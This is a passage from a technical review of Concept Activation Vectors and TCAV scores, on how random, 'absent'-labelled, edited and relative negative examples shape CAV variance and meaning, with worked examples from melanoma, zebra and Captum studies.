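In the later layer, mixed9, a single SVM could easily have given a score of 0.2 or 0.75. Changing the estimator reduced the spread more than adding negatives did. With the difference of means, using ten times as many random images halved the standard deviation in mixed9 and barely changed it in mixed6. The table covers only one concept, one class and one network. The splits also vary the positives, so the negatives don't account for all of the spread.

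According to Wenkmann and Garreau, Soni and colleagues (2020) made CAVs more stable with *Adversarial TCAV*, which adds small adversarial perturbations to the concept examples during training. A second version also includes an orthogonalisation step to separate the concept and non-concept subspaces further. Neither these changes nor Martin's measurements gave a general rule for how the spread depends on the number of negatives, N.

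Wenkmann and Garreau's 1/N rule fills that gap. In their setting, the positives stay fixed, the N negatives are independent draws from the pool, and penalised logistic regression gives an intercept a_N and a coefficient vector b_N, which is the CAV. Their theorem says that for large N,

√N (b_N − b∞) is approximately normal with mean 0 and covariance Σ

where b∞ is the limit of the CAV as N grows. The distance between the CAV and its limit therefore shrinks like 1/√N. Under a further technical condition, this gives the 1/N decline in variance.

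The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The pool surrounds the mean of the positives, the condition that Owen's limit also needs.
- N exp(a_N) approaches a finite constant, so the intercept falls roughly like −log N.
- b_N converges to a fixed vector b∞.
- Extreme activations are rare enough in the pool that |z|² exp(2b · z) has a finite average for every b. Bounded or Gaussian activations satisfy this.

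The theorem therefore assumes convergence and gives its speed and the shape of the remaining error. The doubts in the previous section about whether a pool of images surrounds the positives' mean apply here too. Wenkmann and Garreau prove similar results for hinge loss and for concept activation regions, which use curved boundaries instead of flat ones. The result is easy to derive for the difference of means. With fixed positives, the CAV's variance is that of an average of N activation vectors, which is the pool's total variance divided by N.

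To test the rule, they ran the experiment described earlier, with 50 CAVs at each value of N, ten times. They measured variability by adding up the variances of all the CAV's components. The tests covered four types of data:

- Images: Broden's striped, zigzagged and dotted textures, mainly in ResNet-50 but also in GoogLeNet, MobileNetV3 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16.
- Tables: the male and female concepts in the census data.
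- Text: positive, negative and neutral adjectives, in a sentiment classifier based on the language model BERT and in a small chat model, SmolLM2.
- Images combined with text: visual concepts in CLIP and LLaVA-1.5, two models that process both.

For logistic regression in ResNet-50's layer2, the curve that best fitted the variance was 7.71/N + 0.0999, where N is the number of random images. This gives a variance of 0.871 with 10 images and 0.177 with 100, so ten times as many negatives cut the variance by a factor of about five. A pure 1/N rule would cut it by a factor of ten. The difference comes from the constant 0.0999, which is larger than the 1/N term once N exceeds 77.

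The size of the constant depends heavily on the estimator. This table gives the fits for the same layer and the values they imply.

| Estimator | Fitted variance | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.0999 | 0.871 | 0.177 | 0.126 |
| Hinge loss | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 0.789 | 0.518 | 0.498 |
| Difference of means | 7.24/N + 0.0106 | 0.735 | 0.083 | 0.035 |

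If CAVs are scaled to length 1, their variance equals 1 minus the average cosine between CAVs from separate draws. The variance of 0.871 would then mean an average cosine of 0.13, and 0.177 would mean 0.82.

Wenkmann and Garreau conclude that variance declines roughly as 1/N for all estimators. This describes the difference of means well but overstates the decline for hinge loss, where going from 100 to 300 random images barely reduces the variance. The fits for the BERT classifier show the same pattern, with constants of 0.22 and 0.30 for hinge loss and almost zero for the difference of means.

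Randomness in training may explain much of the hinge-loss constant. Martin found that the SVM software could produce surprisingly different CAVs from the same images when he changed only the random seed, and extra negatives don't necessarily remove this variation. Schmalwasser and colleagues found the same ordering of estimators in eight networks. The average cosine similarity between CAVs trained with different random sets was 0.75 to 0.91 for FastCAV, 0.59 to 0.70 for logistic regression and 0.13 to 0.53 for SVMs. An analyst using the original hinge-loss default may therefore gain more by changing the estimator than by collecting thousands of random images.

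The 1/N rule also leaves out the uncertainty from the positives, because Wenkmann and Garreau hold them fixed. If the analyst could have chosen other striped images, the variance of the difference of means has two parts:

total variance = (variance of positives)/n + (variance of pool)/N

If both sets have the same variance and there are 50 positives, going from 50 to 500 negatives reduces the total variance by 45%, because the positives' contribution doesn't change. Beyond 500, more random images hardly help, and the analyst needs more positives. Schmalwasser and colleagues varied both sets together and recommend at least 60 examples per concept, since the classifier's accuracy stayed high above that number.

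### Why the TCAV score can stay noisy

The fitted curves also show that the variance of the TCAV score levels off above zero. For logistic regression in ResNet-50's layer2, Wenkmann and Garreau fitted the variance as 0.0396/N + 0.00134. That gives a standard deviation of 0.073 with 10 random images and 0.042 with 100, and no number of random images would bring it below 0.037. This floor is much higher in other settings, at about 0.15 in one layer of the BERT classifier and about 0.31 for the male concept in one layer of the income network when they used hinge loss. These floors are extrapolations from N = 300, but they suggest that some scores would stay nearly useless however many negatives the analyst drew.

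To work out how borderline inputs cause this noise, Schnoor and colleagues model the sensitivity of one input as a normal variable with mean μ and variance σ²/N. Its sign is then positive with probability

Φ(√N μ/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If μ is exactly zero, this is Φ(0) = 0.5 for every N. The input's contribution to the score is a coin toss that no amount of data can settle.

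If μ is small but not zero, the sign eventually becomes consistent across draws as the number of negatives grows. For example, an input with μ/σ = 0.05 has a positive sensitivity in 69% of draws with 100 negatives and in 94% with 1,000. Reaching 99% would take more than 2,000. A score may therefore appear to stop improving within the number of negatives an analyst can practically use, even if no input has a sensitivity of exactly zero.

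Averaging over many zebra photographs doesn't remove this noise, because they all use the same CAV and borderline inputs can flip sign together. Suppose 30 of 150 photographs are borderline. If their signs were independent coin tosses, the score would have a standard deviation of about 0.02. If they all flip together, the score jumps by 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.1. In a layer where every input has the same gradient, such as the last block of ResNet-50, all inputs flip together and the score jumps between 0 and 1.

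### One large run or many small ones

For researchers who need the direction itself, for example to steer a network by adding the CAV to its activations or to reduce a bias, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of means with as many random examples as is practical. For researchers who need a TCAV score, they recommend dividing the random examples among several independent runs of modest size and averaging the scores. The variance of an average of s independent scores is the variance of one score divided by s, so adding runs reduces it even when the individual scores don't become less noisy.

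To test this, they split 2,000 random images into different numbers of equal sets and found that the variance of the average score fell as the number of sets grew. According to the fitted curve for layer2, the score from one run with all 2,000 images would have a standard deviation of about 0.037, compared with about 0.009 for the average of 20 runs with 100 images each. Doubling the number of runs made the analysis take about 1.5 times as long in their experiments, because the extra classifiers take time to train. They advise analysts to recalibrate the number of examples for each new network, layer or implementation.

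Schnoor and colleagues argue against splitting the examples into many small runs. Each small run has a noisier CAV, and noise pulls the probability of a positive sign towards 0.5. For the input with μ/σ = 0.05, one run with 2,000 negatives gives a positive sign 99% of the time. With twenty runs of 100 negatives each, the average share of positive signs is about 0.69, and with a hundred runs of 20 each it is about 0.59. The average becomes more stable but moves closer to 0.5. Two analysts who split the same 2,000 images differently could therefore report different scores, even though both scores are reproducible.

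Their alternative, α-TCAV, uses all the examples to compute a single CAV and replaces the yes-or-no count with a graded one. Let S be an input's sensitivity and τ the standard deviation of that sensitivity due to noise in the CAV. The input contributes

Φ(κ S/τ)

to the score, where κ controls how sharply the contribution changes around zero, and the class score is the average over all inputs. With κ = 1 and τ = 0.2, an input with a sensitivity of 0.4 contributes 0.98, one with 0.1 contributes 0.69, and one with −0.3 contributes 0.07. An input near zero contributes about 0.5, so a small change in the CAV no longer flips its contribution from 0 to 1. If the gradient is zero, the method assigns 0.5, whereas the ordinary TCAV score counts the input as negative.

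Schnoor and colleagues single out two values of κ. With κ = 1, each contribution is the probability that the input's true sensitivity is positive, given the data and no prior preference for any value. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the score has the same expected value as the average of s runs, and its variance is no larger. They put the reduction in variance for a single input at roughly a third. Making κ very large recovers the ordinary TCAV score.

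For the input with μ/σ = 0.05 and 2,000 negatives, the expected contribution is 0.94 with κ = 1. With the value of κ that matches 20 runs, it is 0.69, the same as the average of the 20 runs. The matched κ therefore reproduces the average's pull towards 0.5 as well as its stability. Analysts can use the matched κ to compare results with published averages, but should set κ to 1 to find out whether sensitivities are positive.

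These guarantees assume normally distributed sensitivities and a known covariance for the CAV. The covariance matrix of 100,000 activations would be impossible to estimate well from a few hundred images, but α-TCAV needs only its effect along each input's gradient. For the difference of means this is easy to compute:

τ² = (variance of g · x over the positives)/n + (variance of g · z over the negatives)/N

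α-TCAV therefore adds little work to an analysis that already uses the difference of means. For an SVM with random training, the formula would miss the variation from the training procedure, so τ would be too small and the score overconfident.

Neither method can correct for a poorly chosen pool. In the earlier fabric swatch example, averaged runs and α-TCAV would both give a stable score, close to 0 with many random photographs as negatives and close to 1 with other textures.

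## Using images labelled as lacking the concept

With random negatives, the difference of means is s + t, where s is the shift in activations that comes from the concept and t is every other average difference between the positives and the negatives. An analyst can shrink t by taking both sets from the same source and varying only the concept. If the positives are close-up skin photographs with streaks and the negatives are similar photographs without streaks, the effects of magnification, lighting and the skin itself largely cancel.

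A random pool of negatives needs no labels, and a folder of striped textures needs only positives, but a set of images labelled as lacking the concept requires someone to have checked each image and not found it. An unlabelled image doesn't meet that standard. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025), which computes CAVs for chest X-rays, uses studies without the target label, such as cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), as negatives. If the labelling is incomplete, some of these negatives may show the concept.

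The skin-lesion dataset derm7pt has unusually detailed labels. For all 1,011 cases, experts recorded whether each clinical feature was typical or regular, atypical or irregular, or absent.

### The melanoma study

Nicolson and colleagues used derm7pt to re-examine a skin-cancer study by Yan and colleagues (2023). The images from that study aren't public, and it isn't clear from the paper which negatives it used. Nicolson and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, already trained on ImageNet, to recognise melanoma in ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin-lesion photographs. On validation images the model's AUC was 0.91, meaning it ranked a random melanoma above a random other lesion 91% of the time.

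They then trained CAVs for 12 expert-labelled clinical concepts, such as regular streaks and irregular vascular structures (visible blood vessels). They also hand-labelled rulers, dark corners and dark borders as possible confounders, which are things with no medical meaning that the network might use anyway. Each concept had 70 images, and they trained 30 CAVs per concept, each with a new random draw of negatives.

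With random images as negatives, the classifiers for the medical concepts reached accuracies of 50 to 65%, where guessing would give 50%. With images labelled "absent", they reached 60 to 75%. The classifiers for the confounders reached 80 to 90%, which Nicolson and colleagues attribute to the confounders' simplicity.

Part of the gain from "absent" images may reflect a cleaner test rather than a better direction. Each accuracy comes from held-out images of the same two kinds that the classifier trained on, so a CAV trained against random images also faced random images in its test. Suppose that a share p of those look just like the positives and that the rest look like the "absent" images. For one fixed classifier and sets of equal size,

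accuracy against random images = 50% + (1 − p) × (accuracy against absent images − 50%)

With p = 0.5, accuracies of 60 to 75% would fall to between 55 and 62.5%, which is within the range Nicolson and colleagues observed for random negatives. For some features, p could be nearly that high. *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2020) lists 551 derm7pt images under the concept "pigment network", presumably counting typical and atypical networks together. So contamination alone would produce roughly the same jump in accuracy, without any change in the direction.

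### Why opposed concepts came out alike

The direction did change, though, for the worse. Nicolson and colleagues compared the CAVs of different concepts by their cosines, expecting opposed concepts to have negative cosines, or at least to be less similar to each other than to the remaining concepts. With "absent" negatives, the opposed concepts were often the most similar pair. For example, the CAV for regular vascular structures had a cosine of 0.11 with the CAV for irregular vascular structures, and a zero or negative cosine with every other concept's CAV. This pattern disappeared with random negatives.

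Nicolson and colleagues suspect the shared negative set, and the difference of means shows how it could have this effect. Let m1 be the mean activation for regular vessels, m2 the mean for irregular vessels and m− the mean for images without vessels. Define

c = (m1 + m2)/2 − m−

u = (m2 − m1)/2

Here c is what both kinds of vessel have in common compared with no vessels, or "some structure is visible", and u is what makes irregular vessels different from regular ones. The two CAVs are then c − u and c + u, and their dot product is

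(m1 − m−) · (m2 − m−) = |c|² − |u|²

The opposed part u lowers the cosine and the common part c raises it. If c and u are at right angles, a cosine of 0.11 means that |c|² is about 1.25 times |u|². About 55% of each vector's squared length would then represent the presence of vessels, and only 45% would represent whether the vessels are regular.

Random negatives are shared between concepts too, so sharing can't be the whole explanation. What matters is where the shared mean lies. Suppose that a share q of the random images show vessels, half of them regular and half irregular. The pool's mean is then m− + qc, and the dot product becomes

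(1 − q)²|c|² − |u|²

With the ratio of 1.25, this becomes negative once q exceeds about 10%. Random negatives that contain both kinds of vessel remove some of the "vessels are visible" signal from the concept vector and leave the "irregular rather than regular" signal unchanged.

The same arithmetic complicates their result on Elements, a synthetic data set of coloured, textured shapes. They trained networks on it, found negative cosines between mutually exclusive concepts such as red and blue, and concluded that the network had encoded "not blue" into red. But if a pool contains three colours equally often and its mean is the average of the three colours' means, the three differences of means add up to zero. If these differences are equally long, their average cosine is −0.5, whatever the network has learned about colours excluding each other. The cosine between two CAVs always depends partly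 on which negatives the analyst subtracted.

Two CAVs that use the same negative images also share those images' sampling error. If the sample mean of the "absent" images is off by a vector e, both CAVs contain −e, which adds |e|² to their dot product on average. In the extreme case where neither concept affects the activations and all three image sets have the same size and variance, the expected cosine between the CAVs is about 0.5. So 0.11 alone doesn't distinguish common content from common noise. An analyst with enough "absent" images can separate the two by using a different half of them for each concept. The noise term then averages to zero, while |c|² remains.

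Nicolson and colleagues treat the similarity as a sign that the CAVs don't represent their labels. They are right if "regular vascular structures" means regularity. But if the analyst wants to know whether the network responds to regular vessels as opposed to clear skin, c belongs in the vector. The negative set determines which of these questions the analyst is asking, and the positive label doesn't.

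### TCAV scores barely changed

The choice of negatives changed the pattern of cosines but didn't qualitatively change the TCAV scores. With both choices, the scores of many medical concepts agreed across layers, and atypical or irregular features had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect.

The decomposition into c and u may explain why. Suppose that for one photograph of a melanoma, the gradient g of the melanoma output gives g · c = 3 and g · u = 2, so the presence of vessels and their irregularity both raise the output. Half of the random images show vessels.

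| Negative set | Sensitivity to regular vessels | Sensitivity to irregular vessels |
|---|---|---|
| Images labelled "absent" | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Random images | 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 | 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 |

For irregular vessels the two terms have the same sign, so the negatives affect only the size of the sensitivity, and the TCAV score depends only on its sign. For regular vessels the choice of negatives can change the sign. In this example, regular vessels make the image more melanoma-like than no vessels would, but less melanoma-like than the average image in the pool. An analyst who reports only that "the network is sensitive to regular vessels" leaves out the comparison on which the claim depends.

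Although the two sets of scores agreed, Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful TCAV scores. They distrusted the CAVs trained against random images because of their low accuracy, and the ones trained against "absent" images because of their cosines. Their significance test couldn't establish that the scores were meaningful, because it compares a concept's scores with those of random CAVs and doesn't check what a direction represents.

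Higher accuracy didn't resolve the disagreement between layers for the confounders either. The score for rulers was above the baseline in one layer and below it in another, but the two layers' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point.

### High accuracy does not show what a CAV means

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained CAVs for 148 kinds of object from Broden, such as cars, dogs and buildings, in a late layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Each CAV separated 50 images that contain the object from 50 labelled as lacking it.

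One experiment used 50 further images without horses that a trained horse classifier had wrongly labelled as showing one. These false positives became the positive set for a second classifier, so neither of its sets contained a horse. Across all the concepts, the second classifiers detected the real object with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones. The two CAVs for each concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the CAVs for sinks and toilets.

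Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues infer that ordinary CAVs owe much of their accuracy to features that accompany the object, such as pasture for horses. Two things weaken this inference. The false positives were selected because they lay far along the first classifier's direction, so the second classifier's direction would partly match it even if the first direction represented horses perfectly. A picture of a cow may also be a false positive because cows look like horses, rather than because of the pasture.

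The results of their other experiment are harder to explain away. They kept the objects in the test images but replaced the backgrounds with random images that don't contain the concept.

| How they computed the CAV | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy with replaced backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Difference of means | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Training on the object's outline | 0.63 | 0.59 |

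The first two CAVs perform little better than guessing once the background carries no information. Pasted backgrounds look unnatural, which could itself lower accuracy. But the CAV trained on outlines, which learns to respond inside the object's area, lost only four points on the same images. This makes the loss of background information the most likely cause of most of the drop in the first two CAVs, though it doesn't rule out an effect of the pasting, because the outline-trained CAV started with lower accuracy.

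Labels of absence ensure that no negative shows a horse, but the negatives may show less pasture than the positives. A CAV trained with this imbalance can still be useful. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed TCAV scores for the concept dog across all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Whichever way they computed the CAV, dog breeds scored about 0.7 and most other classes scored close to 0.5, so the direction captured something about dogs, even though it also captured other things.

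### Using the opposed category

The simplest way to remove "some structure is visible" is to train irregular vessels against regular ones. The difference of means is then

m2 − m1 = 2u

and both c and the "absent" images drop out. Labels like derm7pt's already allow this, so it costs no extra annotation. Every image in both sets shows vessels, which also removes much of what tends to accompany them.

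Using images labelled as lacking the concept narrows the question a CAV can answer. If the concept is irregular vessels and the negatives show regular ones, the CAV can show whether irregularity matters once vessels are present, but not whether the network responds to the presence of vessels. Regular vessels also don't get an independent score, because swapping the two sets reverses the vector. If irregular vessels score 0.8, regular ones score 0.2, unless some sensitivities are exactly zero. Many concepts, such as a ruler, also have no natural opposite. An analyst can use some other concept for the negatives, but then has to justify the choice.

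### Matching on other attributes

If the two sets differ in diagnosis, age or camera as well as in the concept, an analyst can choose negatives with the same mix of those attributes. Diagnosis is the most important one to match in a melanoma study, because the output under test is the melanoma score. Suppose that 60% of the images with irregular vessels are melanomas, but only 10% of the images without them are. If melanomas differ from other lesions by a shift d in the activations, diagnosis alone contributes 0.5d to the difference of means, and g · d is very likely to be positive and large. Irregular vessels could then get a high TCAV score even if the network ignores vessels.

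*Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) guards against this by requiring analysts to sample the same number of images from each class for each sub-concept in the concept sets. This can mean discarding most of the available images. If 100 "absent" images include 10 melanomas, matching a 60% share of melanomas means keeping those 10 with about 7 others and discarding the remaining 83. Analysts can also match only on recorded attributes, and each additional attribute leaves fewer suitable images.

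In one version of Elements, Nicolson and colleagues allowed only triangles to be red, and the red CAV then had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles". The network was unlikely to be relying on colour, because it had correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles. An analyst could cancel the shape from the comparison by using blue and green triangles as negatives. In another version, every triangle was red and every red shape was a triangle, so there were no triangles of another colour to use as negatives.

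Software can match images without a list of attributes. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) pairs images that differ in one concept, such as a handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3, by choosing the pairing with the smallest total distance between the network's representations. Exact matches are rare because the two digits also differ in style and stroke width. The method assumes that a small distance means similarity in everything except the concept, which is a strong assumption for a CAV because the negatives nearest to a set of streaked lesions may have faint streaks that the labeller missed.

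Pairing alone also doesn't change a CAV computed as a difference of means. If every positive has one partner and every negative is used once, the average difference within pairs equals the difference between the two averages, however an analyst pairs the images. Matching helps such a CAV only by changing which images are included or how they are weighted.

Another approach keeps the same negatives and corrects the vectors afterwards. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) used CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces labelled for the presence or absence of 40 attributes. Beards and neckties often appear together in pictures of men, and their CAVs point in similar directions even though each has clean "absent" negatives. The researchers adjusted all the CAVs at once, penalising every pair that wasn't at right angles. After 300 rounds, the CAVs were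 nearly or completely orthogonal and still separated images with a concept from those without it almost as well as before.

Penalising concept vectors that are not orthogonal needs no new images, but it does need labels for the other concept, and it sets the target angle in advance. A right angle is a reasonable target for beards and neckties. For regular and irregular vessels, it is not obviously better than a cosine of 0.11. If the penalty is too strong, the vectors become orthogonal but no longer point towards their concepts.

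### Removing only the concept

The ideal negative is the same image without the concept. Everything else then cancels pair by pair, and the noise shrinks too. If the activations in both sets have total variance V and the two images of a pair have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the difference of means over n pairs is

2V(1 − ρ)/n

With ρ = 0.9, ten pairs are as precise as a hundred positives and a hundred unrelated negatives.

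Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, used such pairs to measure how far ordinary CAVs deviate from the concept. They pasted timestamps onto skin-lesion photographs, brightened X-rays of hands, and swapped single body parts on computer-drawn birds. They took the change in activations within a pair as the concept's true direction, and compared it with one CAV from an SVM and another from the difference of means. The SVM separated the two sets of images better, but the difference of means was closer to the true direction, so choosing the CAV by accuracy would have selected the worse match. This held for all three data sets in all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16.

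Pahde and colleagues, however, chose concepts that a program can insert exactly, such as a timestamp, which is a patch of pixels. For concepts like irregular streaks, which are part of the lesion, analysts have to rely on image generators, and these make mistakes. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) computes each concept's direction as the mean difference over 100 pairs of edited images. Its standard editing model often got depth, size and spatial position wrong, so two other models produced the pairs for those concepts.

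Checking where the image changed makes edited negatives safer. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) outlines the region that an edit should affect, then requires enough change inside it and very little outside. This check measures visible differences, so it can't show that the result is realistic. For example, only a dermatologist could judge whether a lesion with its streaks painted out still looks real.

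The other precaution is to edit both sets. If only the negatives are edited, any trace the editor leaves, such as smoother texture, enters the CAV with the opposite sign. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors* avoids this by generating a neutral image and editing it towards each end of the concept, for example towards happy and towards sad. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023) applies the same principle to cropping. It builds its random examples from patches of random images, using the same process as for its concept examples, so that the test is less likely to measure the importance of the processing.

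Edited negatives cover a narrow range of images because they are all made from the positives. *From Activation to Specificity* (2026), which searches for concepts in human brain activity rather than in a network, therefore combines them with images of related concepts, which may appear alongside the target but don't require it. To produce the edited negatives, a language model writes ten instructions for each selected positive image, each meant to remove the concept with minimal changes. A filter then discards any negative, edited or not, that still contains the target. This yields roughly 400 to 500 edited negatives for a single concept, and the work is in generating and checking images rather than labelling them.

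Simulators avoid editing errors altogether. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) found no data set of traffic scenes that differ only in a single concept, so it rendered its own in the driving simulator CARLA. Few fields have a simulator that good. For example, no simulator of skin lesions can remove just the streaks. A direction computed from rendered streets describes how the network responds to rendered streets, so the analyst still has to test whether it holds for photographs.

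## Comparing one concept with another

To train what Kim and colleagues call a relative CAV, the analyst uses examples of one concept, C, as positives and examples of another, D, as negatives. In the melanoma example, C is irregular vessels and D is regular vessels. *TCAV: Relative Concept Importance Testing with Linear Concept Activation Vectors* (Kim, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the TCAV paper, explains that an input's position along this vector measures whether it is more relevant to C or to D.

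With three or more concepts, the negatives for each one are the examples of all the others. For striped, dotted and meshed textures, Kim and colleagues train a classifier to separate stripes from dots and mesh combined. In the earlier version of their paper, they present such comparisons as one of the method's key ideas, because a user can compare a few concepts without ranking everything the network might respond to.

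### Subtracting one concept from another

For the difference of means, a relative CAV is

v(C,D) = m_C − m_D

where m_C and m_D are the mean activations of the two example sets. Now take any set R of random images and compute an ordinary CAV for each concept against it. Subtracting one from the other gives

v(C,R) − v(D,R) = (m_C − m_R) − (m_D − m_R) = m_C − m_D = v(C,D)

The random images cancel, so it doesn't matter which ones the analyst used. Anything C and D share, such as the close-up framing of two textures, also cancels.

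The subtraction works only if both CAVs use the same random images and keep their original lengths. Suppose the sensitivities are 5 for C and 3 for D, and the CAVs have lengths 10 and 4. Scaling both CAVs to length 1 changes the sensitivities to 0.5 and 0.75, so D appears to matter more, even though the sensitivity to v(C,D) is still positive.

As with regular and irregular vessels, swapping the two sets reverses the vector, so v(D,C) = −v(C,D). Unless some sensitivities are exactly zero, the two TCAV scores then sum to 1, so the second adds no information.

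Suppose that every zebra photograph has a sensitivity of 5 to stripes and 3 to zigzags when the negatives are random images.

| Negatives | Sensitivity to stripes | Sensitivity to zigzags | Score for stripes | Score for zigzags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random images | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| The other texture | 2 | −2 | 1 | 0 |

The score for zigzags falls from 1 to 0 because a step along v(zigzags, stripes) also removes stripes. Adding zigzags still raises the zebra output by 3, but removing stripes lowers it by 5. Both rows use the same network and differ only in the negative examples.

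The opposite error is just as easy to make. Suppose that, measured against random images, the sensitivity of every fire-engine photograph is −2 to green and −6 to blue. Both colours lower the fire-engine output, so both score 0. Measured against blue, the sensitivity to green is −2 − (−6) = 4, and green scores 1. An analyst who reported only that score would conclude that green is important to fire engines.

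### Adding or removing an alternative

If the negatives are n_D examples of D and n_E examples of E, the difference of means becomes a weighted average of the pairwise comparisons:

v(C, D and E) = [n_D v(C,D) + n_E v(C,E)] / (n_D + n_E)

C therefore has a positive sensitivity when its sensitivity against random images exceeds the weighted average for its alternatives. Adding or removing one alternative can change that average a lot. In the next table, the sensitivities against random images are still 5 for stripes and 3 for zigzags, and they are −7 for dots and 10 for fur. All the sets are the same size.

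| Textures compared | Sensitivity to stripes | Sensitivity to zigzags | Sensitivity to the third texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes and zigzags | 2 | −2 | none |
| Stripes, zigzags and dots | 7 | 4 | −11 |
| Stripes, zigzags and fur | −1.5 | −4.5 | 6 |

Adding dots raises the score for zigzags from 0 to 1, while adding fur instead lowers the score for stripes from 1 to 0. The sizes of the sets matter too. If the analyst has 120 striped images but only 20 dotted ones in the comparison with dots, the negatives for zigzags average about 3.3, and the sensitivity to zigzags is about −0.3 rather than 4.

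Each row of the table sums to zero, which is true of any equal-sized sets. With K concepts whose overall mean is M, the CAV for concept k is

v_k = K/(K − 1) × (m_k − M)

and the K vectors add up to zero. For every photograph, then, at least one concept has a positive sensitivity unless all of them are zero. With three concepts, at least one must reach a score of 1/3, and in a layer where all photographs have the same gradient, at least one must score 1. This holds even if none of the three has anything to do with the class.

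The earlier version describes a result of this kind. The researchers compared honeycombed, lace-like and bumpy textures for the class zebra. They expected none of them to matter, but lace-like got a high score. They suggest that the choice of negatives can accidentally align a CAV with something related to the class, and they filtered out the result by testing lace-like images against random ones. Accidental alignment may have contributed, but comparing three irrelevant textures would tend to give one of them a high score anyway.

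The weighted average is exact only for the difference of means. If an analyst trains a classifier to separate stripes from zigzags and plain walls, the zigzags will probably influence the direction more than their share of the images suggests, because they are harder to tell from stripes.

The concepts used as negative examples affect what a CAV measures. In the earlier version, the researchers trained a stripes CAV with checkered and knitted textures as negative examples, then ranked photographs of corgis by their similarity to it. The most similar photographs contained a striped tube or vertical blinds. The least similar ones contained checkered or knitted patterns, so low similarity indicated those patterns rather than an absence of stripes.

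### Rereading the best-known TCAV results

The most widely repeated TCAV results come from two ImageNet classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception v3. Stripes scored high for zebra, red for fire engine, female for apron, and arms for dumbbell. Kim and colleagues label the chart of these results "Relative TCAV", so each high score is evidence that the network favours the concept over the average of the alternatives in its set. A high score doesn't show that the concept raises the output compared with an ordinary photograph, or that the low-scoring alternatives reduce it.

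For stripes and zebras this hardly affects the conclusion, because stripes also score high against random photographs in GoogLeNet.

Colours are well suited to relative CAVs. The earlier version used synthetic pictures with randomly generated colour values, which look nothing like photographs. A red CAV trained against random photographs would contain a large "synthetic picture" component, but this cancels when the negatives are synthetic pictures in other colours. The finding that yellow influences the cab class more than the other colours do is convincing as a relative claim.

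The same experiments found that red was important for cucumber, which the researchers attribute to pictures that also include red vegetables, such as tomatoes. They may be right, but the score alone isn't enough to establish this. Suppose the sensitivities measured against random images were 4 for green, 0 for yellow, −10 for blue and −1 for red. The other three colors average −2, so red would have a relative sensitivity of 1 even though it lowers the cucumber output. Comparing red with green alone would give −5.

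The researchers also computed these earlier scores differently, by adding the whole CAV to an image's activations and counting how often the probability of the class rose. That probability can also rise because the outputs for competing classes fall, which is another reason not to read the score as a direct effect of red on cucumber.

For apron, the conclusion depends on the negative set. Kim and colleagues' software documentation describes learning a gender concept from examples of "female, and something not female". If the negatives are pictures of men, both sets contain people, so the presence of a person cancels out, and a high score means that the network associates aprons with women more than with men. Pictures of men could still raise the apron output compared with pictures of empty rooms. If the negatives are pictures without people, the CAV includes the presence of a person, and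 a CAV for men trained against the same negatives might score just as high.

The earlier version has a similar result for women and the class "bikini", which it attributes to training pictures that show people wearing bikinis rather than the clothing alone. That would explain a high score for women when the negative examples are pictures without people, but not when they are pictures of men.

The dumbbell result agrees with earlier DeepDream images, in which dumbbells appeared with an arm attached. DeepDream alters an image to exaggerate whatever activates part of a network. The TCAV test used only 30 pictures of arms, which the researchers collected by hand because ImageNet had no label for arms. The result is evidence that the network associates dumbbells with arms more than with the other concepts tested. If those concepts were all objects, legs or faces might also have scored high. Training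 a concept vector for arms against other body parts would test whether the association is specific to arms.

### Captum's two kinds of comparison

Captum's image tutorial includes both random and relative negatives for the same network and class. For each CAV, the software reports a score for the concept and one for the negatives. These are its scores for the class zebra in three layers of GoogLeNet:

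| Layer | Stripes | First random set | Stripes | Second random set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inception4c | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| inception4d | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| inception4e | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Each pair of scores sums to 1, and the average sensitivities that Captum prints are equal and opposite, such as 1.75 and −1.75. A score of 0 for random photographs doesn't mean that the network has learned to treat them as evidence against zebras. Likewise, a low score for a named set, such as "dotted", doesn't by itself mean that the network treats dots as evidence against zebras.

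The tutorial then compares stripes, zigzags and dots with one another. Stripes score very high in all three layers compared with the other textures, and the tutorial concludes that stripes are essential for predicting zebra. The two experiments support a narrower claim, that a step towards stripes from either ordinary photographs or other textures raises the zebra output. The tutorial doesn't compare zigzags or dots with random photographs, so their lower scores could mean they reduce the zebra output or only raise it less than stripes do.

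Captum's text tutorial uses a named alternative instead of random examples. It tests the concept "positive adjectives" in a network that classifies film reviews by sentiment. The negative examples are five "neutral" sets of random excerpts from poems. Positive adjectives score consistently high for three positive sentences, and lower than the neutral sets for three negative sentences.

The positive examples in that test contain a word or two, such as "so good", surrounded by full stops, while the poem excerpts are mostly unbroken runs of words. The CAV therefore also separates sparse text from dense text, and all five neutral sets have this problem. Using negative adjectives surrounded by the same full stops would remove the problem, but the analyst would then be comparing positive words with negative ones instead of neutral ones.

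### Vectors built from the boundary between two concepts

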